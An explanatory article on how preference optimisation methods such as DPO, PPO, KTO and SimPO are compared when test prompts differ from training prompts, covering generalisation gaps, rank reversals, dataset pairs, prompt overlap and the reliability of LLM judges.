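# Out-of-distribution evaluation of preference optimisation methods

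## Preference optimisers and the prompts they are trained on

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. The training methods for this stage, called preference optimisers, include PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. All of them make the model favour the answers that raters (people, or another AI model standing in for them) preferred, but they differ in how they use the judgments to update the model. To compare two methods, researchers usually train a model with each method on the same judgments, then count how often a judge prefers each model's answers. The test prompts often resemble the training prompts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation repeats the comparison on prompts of a different kind to see whether the same method wins.

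### From one preference record to a trained model

Preference optimisers train on preference records, each containing a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In an invented example, the prompt is a question from a cooking forum, "Can I freeze a sauce made with cream?" The better answer is yes, with a warning that the cream may separate and a way to whisk it back together. The worse answer is just yes. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents a file format for such data in which the record has a "chosen" and a "rejected" column, each holding a conversation that starts from the same prompt. The record includes no score or reason, so the training method receives only the order of the answers, though a human reader can guess that the rater valued the warning.

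Before developers use the record, they pretrain the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model might well continue the cream question with three more questions from the same forum. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers, which can include the better answer in the record.

Imitation ignores the worse answer in each pair, though. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-350M, on only the better answers in a public dialogue dataset and found that the probability it gave to the worse ones rose too. The two answers to a prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format, and nothing in the SFT loss penalises the worse one. Preference optimisation adds that penalty. It normally starts from the SFT model, and developers often keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model,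 to measure how far training has moved the new model away from it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for collecting comparisons and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Most prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions in a web interface. Over 96% of the data was in English. In the comparison data, 45.6% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. OpenAI split the data by user, so nobody's prompts appeared in both training and test. This makes it a fair test on new users of the same product, who have much the same habits as the users in the training data.

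### The preference model and the penalty

Most preference optimisers rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse one and $r(x,y)$ for a hidden score, the reward. The model gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

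If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These predictions depend only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding ten to the reward of every possible answer to a prompt about cream sauce doesn't change them.

Given a reward, the usual aim is to raise it without straying far from the reference model:

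$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of one have moved from those of the other, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: a learned reward is accurate only near the answers it came from, and an unpenalised model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible model under this objective has a closed form,

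$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal model writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times as often.

The average runs over only the training prompts ($x\sim D$). The model's behaviour on other prompts is not evaluated during training, so it depends on how the network generalises. Two methods that score similarly on $D$ can therefore behave differently on other prompts.

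### The methods one by one

The oldest route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a separate reward model, which developers fit to the records by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The language model then writes its own answers to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model by maximising

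$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

For each token (a word or piece of a word), $\rho_t$ is its new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage $A_t$ is how much better the outcome was than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping because unconstrained steps would be too large. Once $\rho_t$ has passed the limit in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward.

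The "expected" part of the advantage comes from yet another network, the value model, typically about as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without it. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

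Four answers with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The update is otherwise close to PPO's, with the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. (The abbreviation has a double: *TPO* (2026), a paper on making DPO robust to shifts, lists a different method under the same four letters.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

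$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The quantity $s$ is the implicit reward, which is high when training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. It needs little compute and is fairly stable because the model generates no text during training.

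Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each answer needs only a label, desirable or undesirable, and with $r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big] & \text{if undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

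The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the reference model, and the two $\lambda$ weights compensate when one label is more common than the other. If the model raises the probability of a good answer through a change that also moves it far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. A pair such as the cream-sauce record becomes two labelled examples.

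Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) folds SFT and preference learning into one stage. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the model's average (geometric mean) probability per token of an answer, and let $\mathrm{odds} = P/(1-P)$. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

If the average token probability is 0.5 for the better answer and 0.2 for the worse, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and their ratio is 4. Training raises this ratio while teaching the model to imitate the better answer. Hong and colleagues use no reference model, so only the imitation term anchors the training.

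SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, also drops the reference model but keeps the shape of DPO:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps long answers from being penalised merely for their length, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer should win. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO's implicit reward is not what a model uses to generate text. They found that after DPO training, the better answer had the higher average likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. They also found that SimPO models stayed close to their starting point without any KL penalty, and credited this partly to a small learning rate and partly to training prompts from many domains, which a developer with a narrow dataset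 cannot count on.

Best-of-$N$ sampling does no preference training on the language model at all. The SFT model writes $N$ answers, and a reward model picks one:

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k\le N} r(x,y_k).$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling from the SFT model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and that best-of-$N$ can win at most $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons against single answers from that model. For $N=16$, these bounds are 1.84 and 94%. Best-of-$N$ is a useful baseline in OOD tests because any failure on new prompts must come from the reward model or the SFT model.

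| Method | Online or offline | Reference model | Paired judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model + PPO | Online | Yes | For the reward model |
| GRPO | Online | Usually | For the reward model, if there is one |
| DPO | Offline | Yes | Yes |
| KTO | Offline | Yes | No, labels suffice |
| ORPO | Offline | No | Yes |
| SimPO | Offline | No | Yes |
| Best-of-$N$ | No preference training; picks among fresh answers | Writes the answers | For the reward model |

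The table agrees with the one in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey that treats the trained methods as related. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of answers, while online methods learn from answers the model writes during training. The qualifier "if there is one" applies to GRPO because, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) points out, the reward can also come from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a mathematical result with the known one.

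The distinction between online and offline methods is less strict than the online/offline column suggests. In half of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five fresh answers per prompt, used a ranking model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the offline methods on those pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on fixed answers, with a reward of +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. A result for DPO or PPO therefore depends partly on where the answers came from. It also depends on the prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that DPO relies on the coverage of its dataset, and that well-tuned PPO on fresh samples can match or beat DPO on hard tasks.

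### When the test prompts come from elsewhere

The source distribution is the kind of prompt used in preference training, and an in-distribution test uses new prompts of that kind. The target distribution is a different kind of prompt, on which people test or use the trained model, and tests on it are out-of-distribution. The prompts can change (prompt shift), and so can the model or person that wrote the answers being compared (response shift). *TPO* adds the case where the judgments change because raters are noisy or want different things.

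*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example, trained models on human judgments of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on news articles without further training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised the articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, though its summaries were about half as long.

To put a number on the change, researchers use the generalisation gap. If $S(A)$ is the score of method $A$, commonly its win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer), then

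$$\mathrm{gap}(A) = S_{\text{source}}(A) - S_{\text{target}}(A).$$

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) computes the gap from a rate that counts ties as successes. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses plain win rates, so the sizes of the gaps in the two papers can't be compared directly. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that is equally poor everywhere has a gap of zero.

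For choosing between methods the order matters more than the gap. A rank reversal occurs when method A scores above method B on the source distribution and below it on the target distribution. The two quantities are linked by simple subtraction:

$$\text{A's lead on target} = \text{A's lead on source} - \big(\mathrm{gap}(A) - \mathrm{gap}(B)\big).$$

If the new prompts lower both methods' win rates by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. B overtakes A only if A's win rate drops more than B's by a margin larger than A's original lead. The win rates below are invented, and A starts 8 points ahead in each example.

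| Outcome | A, source | B, source | A, target | B, target | Gap of A | Gap of B | A's lead on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead persists | 70 | 62 | 58 | 51 | 12 | 11 | +7 |
| Lead vanishes | 70 | 62 | 55 | 55 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Order reverses | 70 | 62 | 49 | 56 | 21 | 6 | −7 |

A's score drops by at least 12 points in every row, and B's drops too, so the drop alone is little help in choosing a model. A remains the better choice where its lead persists, but where the lead vanishes, a developer might as well use whichever method costs less to run. The source ranking leads to the wrong model only in the bottom row. Real scores rarely tie exactly, and a target lead of one or two points for either method on a few hundred prompts may be noise, so it is easy to misreport a vanished lead as a reversal.

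Users' prompts differ from those in readily available datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, and tested the results on their customers' prompts. Against the plain SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. Neither public collection contained preference judgments, so the result doesn't compare preference optimisation methods, but it does show that the prompts and example answers in a respected dataset can be a poor match for what users ask.

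Most papers that introduce a method, however, report a single ranking. Meng and colleagues trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ranked the methods on three chat benchmarks, but reported no separate score on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The order differed even among those benchmarks. With the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model, DPO and ORPO both scored 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2 before correction for answer length, and DPO led by 26.8% to 24.5% after it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, ORPO led by 20.8% to 16.3%. This difference is reason enough to distrust a single ranking, although it is not a rank reversal in the sense above because neither benchmark is the source distribution. The size of a lead also varies between benchmarks. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured KTO 13.5 points ahead of DPO on school mathematics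 problems and 0.4 points ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

Some papers test on unfamiliar prompts but cannot show whether the ranking of preference optimisers changes there. *DeepSeekMath* treats most of its benchmarks as out-of-domain and reports gains on them, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese mathematics test, but on these benchmarks it compares the GRPO-trained model only with its own starting point, not with a model trained by another preference optimiser. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) chose an OOD test for DPO and SimPO because it resembles releasing a model to the public, but they report the ranking only on the target prompts. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier OOD studies typically examined one objective alone, either DPO or PPO,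 so they have no ranking to compare.

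## Choosing training prompts and test prompts

An OOD test needs one set of prompts for training and at least one other for testing. A rank reversal is hard to explain if the two sets differ in many ways at once, and may not appear if they hardly differ. The researcher also needs a way to tell whether a low test score comes from the training or from test prompts that are hard for every model.

### What can change

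The cooking-forum record from earlier has a user who asks whether a cream sauce can go in the freezer, and a rater who prefers the answer with a warning. A test could depart from that record in any of these ways:

| What changes | Example | Part of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Can I run this pump dry for an hour?" | Prompt |
| Style | "Kindly advise whether dairy-based sauces tolerate freezing." | Prompt |
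| Task | "Summarise this sauce recipe in one sentence." | Prompt |
| Difficulty | "How long do 200 litres of the sauce take to freeze through?" | Prompt |
| Language | "¿Puedo congelar una salsa con nata?" | Prompt |
| Harm category | A request for help with hacking becomes one for help with an assault | Prompt |
| Chat to tool use | "Order the cream for this recipe from my usual shop." | Prompt |
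| Author of the answers | Same question, but a language model wrote the answers | Answers |
| Raters' standard | Same question and answers, but the rater prefers the bare yes | Judgment |

Write $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the pair of answers and $s$ for the judgment. The probability of meeting a given record is then a product of three factors:

$$P(x,v,s) = P(x)\,P(v\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,v).$$

Prompt shift changes the first factor, response shift changes the second, and a shift in people's preferences changes the third. *TPO* uses this decomposition and adds group shift, in which the same groups of records appear in different proportions. A product that gains many users in one country undergoes group shift even if nobody changes how they write.

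*TPO* also tests shifts one at a time, using artificial shifts built from a public dataset of emotional messages. It replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, blends two reward functions to change the preferences, and reweights six clusters of records to change the groups. With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO ranked 86.9% of answer pairs correctly without a shift and between 81.8% and 83.2% under the various shifts. All three shifts together lowered its accuracy less than the group shift alone. Artificial shifts allow tight control, but replacing words with synonyms leaves topic, task and difficulty unchanged, so it is a weak substitute for testing on new users.

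In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used more natural data to separate prompt shift from response shift. For prompt shift, they trained on judgments of Reddit summaries and tested on judgments of news summaries. The same labellers had judged both, which should keep their standard roughly constant. For response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B and used GPT-4 to judge them by UltraFeedback's protocol.

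They could do this because they tested whether a model ranks two given answers correctly. Most comparisons of preference optimisers instead have the trained model write an answer. New prompts then lead to new answers, so the researcher can't change the prompts while keeping the answers fixed.

A change in preferences needs no new text at all. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, describe what a user wants as an angle $\theta$ between two qualities, helpfulness and verbosity. An answer with helpfulness score $r_h$ and verbosity score $r_v$ is worth

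$$r_h\cos\theta + r_v\sin\theta$$

to that user. Suppose a short answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and a long one scores 5 and 6. A user who cares only about helpfulness ($\theta = 0$) prefers the short answer, but beyond about 14 degrees the long one wins. Mao and colleagues use the term "preference coverage gap" for the angles that lie far from any in the training data. An optimiser that fits the source raters very closely could lose its lead in this gap even if it handles the new prompts perfectly well.

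### The dataset pairs in use

The same few dataset pairs recur in published comparisons. In the table, an asterisk marks a prompt invented in the style of the dataset. The other prompts paraphrase real ones.

| Source → target | Source prompt | Target prompt | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR → CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a post about a flatmate who steals food* | Summarise an article on video technology in football | Style, length and subject |
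| AskEngineers → AskCulinary | Why does my pump lose pressure when the water is hot?* | Do the vegetables under a roast turkey flavour it, or just stop the fat burning? | Topic and kind of expertise |
| Cybercrime → violence, both in PKU-SafeRLHF | How can I read my ex's email?* | How can I hurt my neighbour without getting caught?* | Harm category |
| SafeRLHF → HH-RLHF | How do I open a lock that isn't mine?* | My neighbour is away. How would someone get past his alarm?* | Origin of the data |
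| AlpacaFarm → AlpacaEval | How many hours would it take to paint a 12-by-12-foot room? | Suggest a gift for a colleague who is retiring* | Collection of instructions |
| AlpacaFarm → Sequential Instructions | As above | Name three rivers, order them by length, then describe the longest* | Number of steps |
| AlpacaFarm → Reddit TL;DR | As above | Summarise a post about a flatmate who steals food* | Task |
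| UltraFeedback → public chat benchmarks | Explain vaccines to a ten-year-old* | Describe a beach without using the letter "e"* | Task, constraints and difficulty |

The first three pairs come from Karouzos and colleagues. The two sides of their summarisation pair differ in several ways. The Reddit side has 92,000 human judgments and prompts averaging 310 tokens, while the news side has 287,000 examples averaging 760 tokens. The answer the model must beat also changes, from a Reddit user's casual summary to a newspaper's highlights. Researchers can use this pair to test whether a ranking holds after a large change, but not to identify which part of the change altered it.

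AskEngineers and AskCulinary are both Reddit advice forums with prompts of similar length (155 and 120 tokens), but they differ in what counts as a good reply. A DPO model trained on AskEngineers answered a question about turkey with a long account of dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. An engineer might well like that answer, but a cook would probably have written more about the gravy.

The shift between the two harm categories is the cleanest of the three prompt shifts. Both categories come from one dataset with one labelling scheme, and their prompts are very short, averaging 26 and 23 tokens. Karouzos and colleagues kept the categories from overlapping, so a request that involves both hacking and violence should not appear in either.

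Ahrabian and colleagues kept the goal the same and changed the source of the data. SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF are both used to train safe and helpful assistants, but their samples come from different distributions, for example an AI for one and human experts for the other.

Janiak and colleagues trained on 9,686 instructions from AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, and tested on 1,033 more of the same kind. For out-of-distribution tests, they used AlpacaEval (805 prompts), Sequential Instructions (533) and Reddit TL;DR (1,311). Only 0.7% of the training prompts ask for a summary, and most of those involve formal articles, so summarising Reddit posts is an almost new task in a new style.

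At low sampling temperature, DPO's factuality score fell by 14.6 points on AlpacaEval and rose by 4.9 on the Reddit posts, and every other method also did worst on AlpacaEval. One would expect the opposite, because AlpacaEval, like the training data, consists of general instructions. A separate classifier for unsupported claims scored the factuality of summaries, so the Reddit gap compares two different measures, which may partly explain the result. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how far apart two datasets are by their descriptions.

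For harmful requests, Janiak and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on two other safety datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. They concede that any safety dataset is hard to call truly out-of-distribution, because the creators of such datasets try to include every kind of harm. A split by harm category, like Karouzos and colleagues', avoids this problem.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, also trained on UltraFeedback but, unlike Meng and colleagues, tested on it too. They compared their method, RPO, with KTO and other methods on 10,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They also tested on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench (multi-turn conversations), IFEval (explicit constraints, such as a forbidden letter) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

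Each of their held-out prompts came with an answer that earned the maximum reward. This selection probably favours easy prompts, so the source results may look better than they would with a random sample. They also score each method separately on these prompts, using automatic measures such as similarity to the best recorded answer. On the public benchmarks, they report only how often RPO beats each rival method, so a reader can't directly compare the rivals with one another.

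None of these pairs covers a shift from one language to another or from chat to tool use. A developer planning either kind of deployment will have to build a new pair.

### The starting model's score

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B won 44.97% of comparisons on TL;DR and 15.96% on CNN/DailyMail before any alignment. Preference training therefore can't have caused the 29.01-point gap.

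Karouzos and colleagues then trained the model on Reddit data alone, first with SFT and then with DPO. It reached 89.87% on the source and 58.09% on the target, a gap of 31.78 points. Training had widened the gap by less than three points, since the source score had risen by 44.90 points and the target score by 42.13. Without the starting scores, the final gap could be mistaken for heavy specialisation in Reddit posts. After SFT alone, the gap was 23.50 points, smaller than at the start.

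The size of the effect depends somewhat on the scale. DPO multiplied the odds of a win by about eleven on Reddit posts and about seven on news articles, so the source clearly benefited more in terms of odds. On either scale, most of the improvement carried over to the news articles.

OLMo-3-7B has a different starting gap on the same data, scoring 41.78% on TL;DR and 39.14% on CNN/DailyMail before alignment. The gap therefore depends on the model, and a researcher has to measure the starting scores for each model.

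Safety tests need the same control. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model, trained only on general instructions, gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 57.9% of those from BeaverTails and 91.4% of those from DataAdvisor. Since the model had no safety training on any of these datasets, the differences must come from the test sets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers had selected test prompts to which both recorded answers were safe, which may have excluded the requests most likely to draw a harmful answer.

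Methods that start from the same model share its gap, so the starting score can't create or remove a rank reversal. The control prevents researchers from wrongly attributing to the optimiser a difficulty that existed before training.

The choice of starting model also matters. Karouzos and colleagues began with pretrained models to isolate the effect of each later stage. Faye and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, began with instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already trained on other prompts, possibly including the target. Even a pretrained model may have been trained on the news articles, and Lin and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of their models is not public. In practice, then, "out-of-distribution" means different from the data used in the last stage of training.

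### Training on the target and reversing the direction

A model trained on the target shows roughly how high a score is possible there. If it scores no better than the model trained on the source, the source-trained model lost little performance in the transfer. For a fair comparison, the researcher should train both models with the same optimiser and the same number of preference records.

Fine-tuning on example answers from the target domain is not enough. After Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate news highlights, it won 54.90% of comparisons against those highlights on CNN/DailyMail, a lower rate than the DPO model trained only on Reddit. A model trained to imitate the highlights is unlikely to beat them by much.

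Their other target-trained models used pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger model supplies the preferences. Llama-3.3-70B wrote new summaries of each article, which were treated as better than the original highlights. DPO on these pairs reached 78.50% on the target, about 20 points above DPO on human judgments of Reddit summaries. Some of the gain might come from the stronger model's writing, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the procedure with Reddit posts. That model scored 62.88% on news. The 15.62-point difference between the two pseudo-labelled models is a better estimate of what target prompts contribute.

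There were about three times as many news examples as Reddit judgments, which could have distorted this comparison. Karouzos and colleagues therefore cut the synthetic data by 90%, and the DPO model's target score fell only to 77.08%. A stricter ceiling was possible for AskCulinary because that dataset has its own human preferences.

Equal data doesn't guarantee equal compute, since an online method such as PPO may use far more compute than DPO on the same prompts. Faye and colleagues gave every method the same data and compute budget, which was easier because all of their methods were offline. If compute must differ, researchers can at least report how much each method used.

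Running the transfer in both directions separates an easy test set from a good match between training and testing. Call the datasets $X$ and $Y$, and let $S(i,j)$ be the score of a model trained on $i$ and tested on $j$. As a rough model, suppose that

$$S(i,j) = q_i + e_j + m\,[i=j],$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the training data, $e_j$ is the ease of the test set, and $m$ is a bonus that applies only when the two match. Adding the two matched scores and subtracting the two crossed ones cancels quality and ease, which leaves

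$$m = \tfrac12\big[S(X,X)+S(Y,Y)-S(X,Y)-S(Y,X)\big].$$

Suppose a method trained on $X$ scores 70 on $X$ and 45 on $Y$, and after training on $Y$ it scores 64 on $X$ and 55 on $Y$. The ordinary generalisation gap from $X$ to $Y$ is 25 points. The formula gives a matching bonus of 8, so the other 17 points arise because $X$ is the easier test. Real scores won't add up this neatly, but separating the two effects requires the reverse run, in which the method is trained on $Y$.

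Lin and colleagues came closest to this design. They trained models separately on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They tested each model on all three datasets and three more, and repeated the experiment with three language models and three random seeds. If a method does badly on one of the five datasets it wasn't trained on, the cause may be something particular to that dataset, but poor results on all five are much harder to explain that way. Karouzos and colleagues ran each of their tests in only one direction, without swapping the training and test data, and list this as a limitation.

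### Overlapping prompts and training for the benchmark

Datasets with different names, or from different months, can contain the same prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month discarded an average of 20.14% of the prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies.

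Prompts on the same site also changed over time, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% by December 2024. A split by date can therefore leave old prompts in the test set while changing its mix of languages.

The audit's method works for any pair of datasets. It looks for exact matches, then converts each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and flags pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.95. A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases but would also remove prompts that only share a topic. Close checking matters most for related datasets, such as PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which came from the same research group and which Janiak and colleagues used as source and target.

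Training data that resembles a benchmark can raise scores on it considerably, even when no prompts are copied. *The Leaderboard Illusion* fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Chatbot Arena data in the mix. It then tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same site, and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

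| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. The models were trained with SFT, so the experiment doesn't show which preference optimiser would benefit most from such data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a second chat benchmark with unrelated prompts would have been a better check on whether the models had improved at conversation in general. But the gain of 26.4 points is far larger than the typical gap between optimisers. On the same benchmark, Meng and colleagues measured ORPO only 4.5 points ahead of DPO. When two papers use different training prompts, a difference in their Arena-Hard scores may therefore have little to do with their methods.

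Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions that they can adjust their training data mix to match the benchmark's, or generate synthetic prompts from a small sample of its prompts.

Choosing checkpoints by their target scores is a milder case. Ahrabian and colleagues tried several SFT settings and kept the model that scored best on the test set. Every optimiser then started from that model, so the choice gave none of them an obvious advantage. However, the target scores are probably somewhat higher than a developer without access to the target could expect. Using a separate validation set from the source would have avoided this.

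### What a study should report

- The source and every target dataset, with the number and average length of the prompts and a few examples from each.
- Which parts of the record change (prompts, answers, judgments), and who wrote the comparison answers on each side.
- The starting model, and whatever is known about its earlier training.
- The scores of the starting model and the SFT model on both sides.
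- Every method's score on both sides, since a gap alone hides the ranking.
- The score of a model trained on the target with the same optimiser and the same number of records, or the reason for leaving it out.
- The data and compute that each method used, including any answers it generated during training.
- How the researchers searched for overlapping prompts, what threshold they used and how many prompts they removed.
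- Whether anyone used target prompts to choose data, settings or checkpoints.
- Results on at least two targets, and in the reverse direction wherever the target has preference judgments.

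## Scoring the models and comparing the two rankings

Once the prompts are chosen, each model answers them and a scorer gives each answer a numerical score. The scorer may be a group of people, a language model, a reward model, a safety classifier or a program that checks for a known result. Like the models, the scorer may perform worse on new prompts. If it is biased towards one method on the target but not on the source, the ranking can reverse even when the relative quality of the answers has not changed.

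### What can go wrong with each scorer

Researchers check the other scorers against human raters, but a rater who can judge a summary of a Reddit post may be unable to tell good advice about a pump from bad. For their two Reddit advice forums, on engineering and cooking, Karouzos and colleagues recruited volunteers, three per forum, to compare 60 pairs of answers. They did not require expertise in either subject. Excluding ties, two raters agreed on average 69% of the time about engineering answers and 77% about cooking answers.

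Most published comparisons use another language model as the judge, called an LLM judge. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano and checked it against the same volunteers. It agreed with individual raters on 62–80% of comparisons, while raters agreed with each other on 69–77%. It could therefore replace one of these volunteers, though not necessarily an engineer or a cook.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 between the judge and the raters. Between raters, it averaged 0.25 on one forum and 0.30 on the other. With at most 60 comparisons per rater, an agreement rate of 75% is also uncertain by about plus or minus 11 points. Karouzos and colleagues didn't repeat the check for summaries, where the change of domain was largest, but cited earlier studies of GPT-4 as a judge.

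Agreement also depends on the question. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge with expert annotators on 1,920 answers and found 98.4% agreement on safety but 84.8% on proactivity, meaning whether a refusal also offers a useful alternative.

Whether a model can replace a human judge also depends on who wrote the answers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested GPT-5.4-mini as a substitute for a human reviewer. The model passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models, and a comparison of preference optimisers produces only the latter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' bias towards certain styles and warns that it could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown formatting. A method that picks up heavy formatting from its source prompts might then score higher on any target.

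An LLM judge also can't detect repetition across answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that about 10% of the news summaries from their pseudo-labelled DPO model followed one template, from "The article discusses" to "The article also recommends", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. Each summary was fluent by itself, so the judge had no basis for giving it a lower score.

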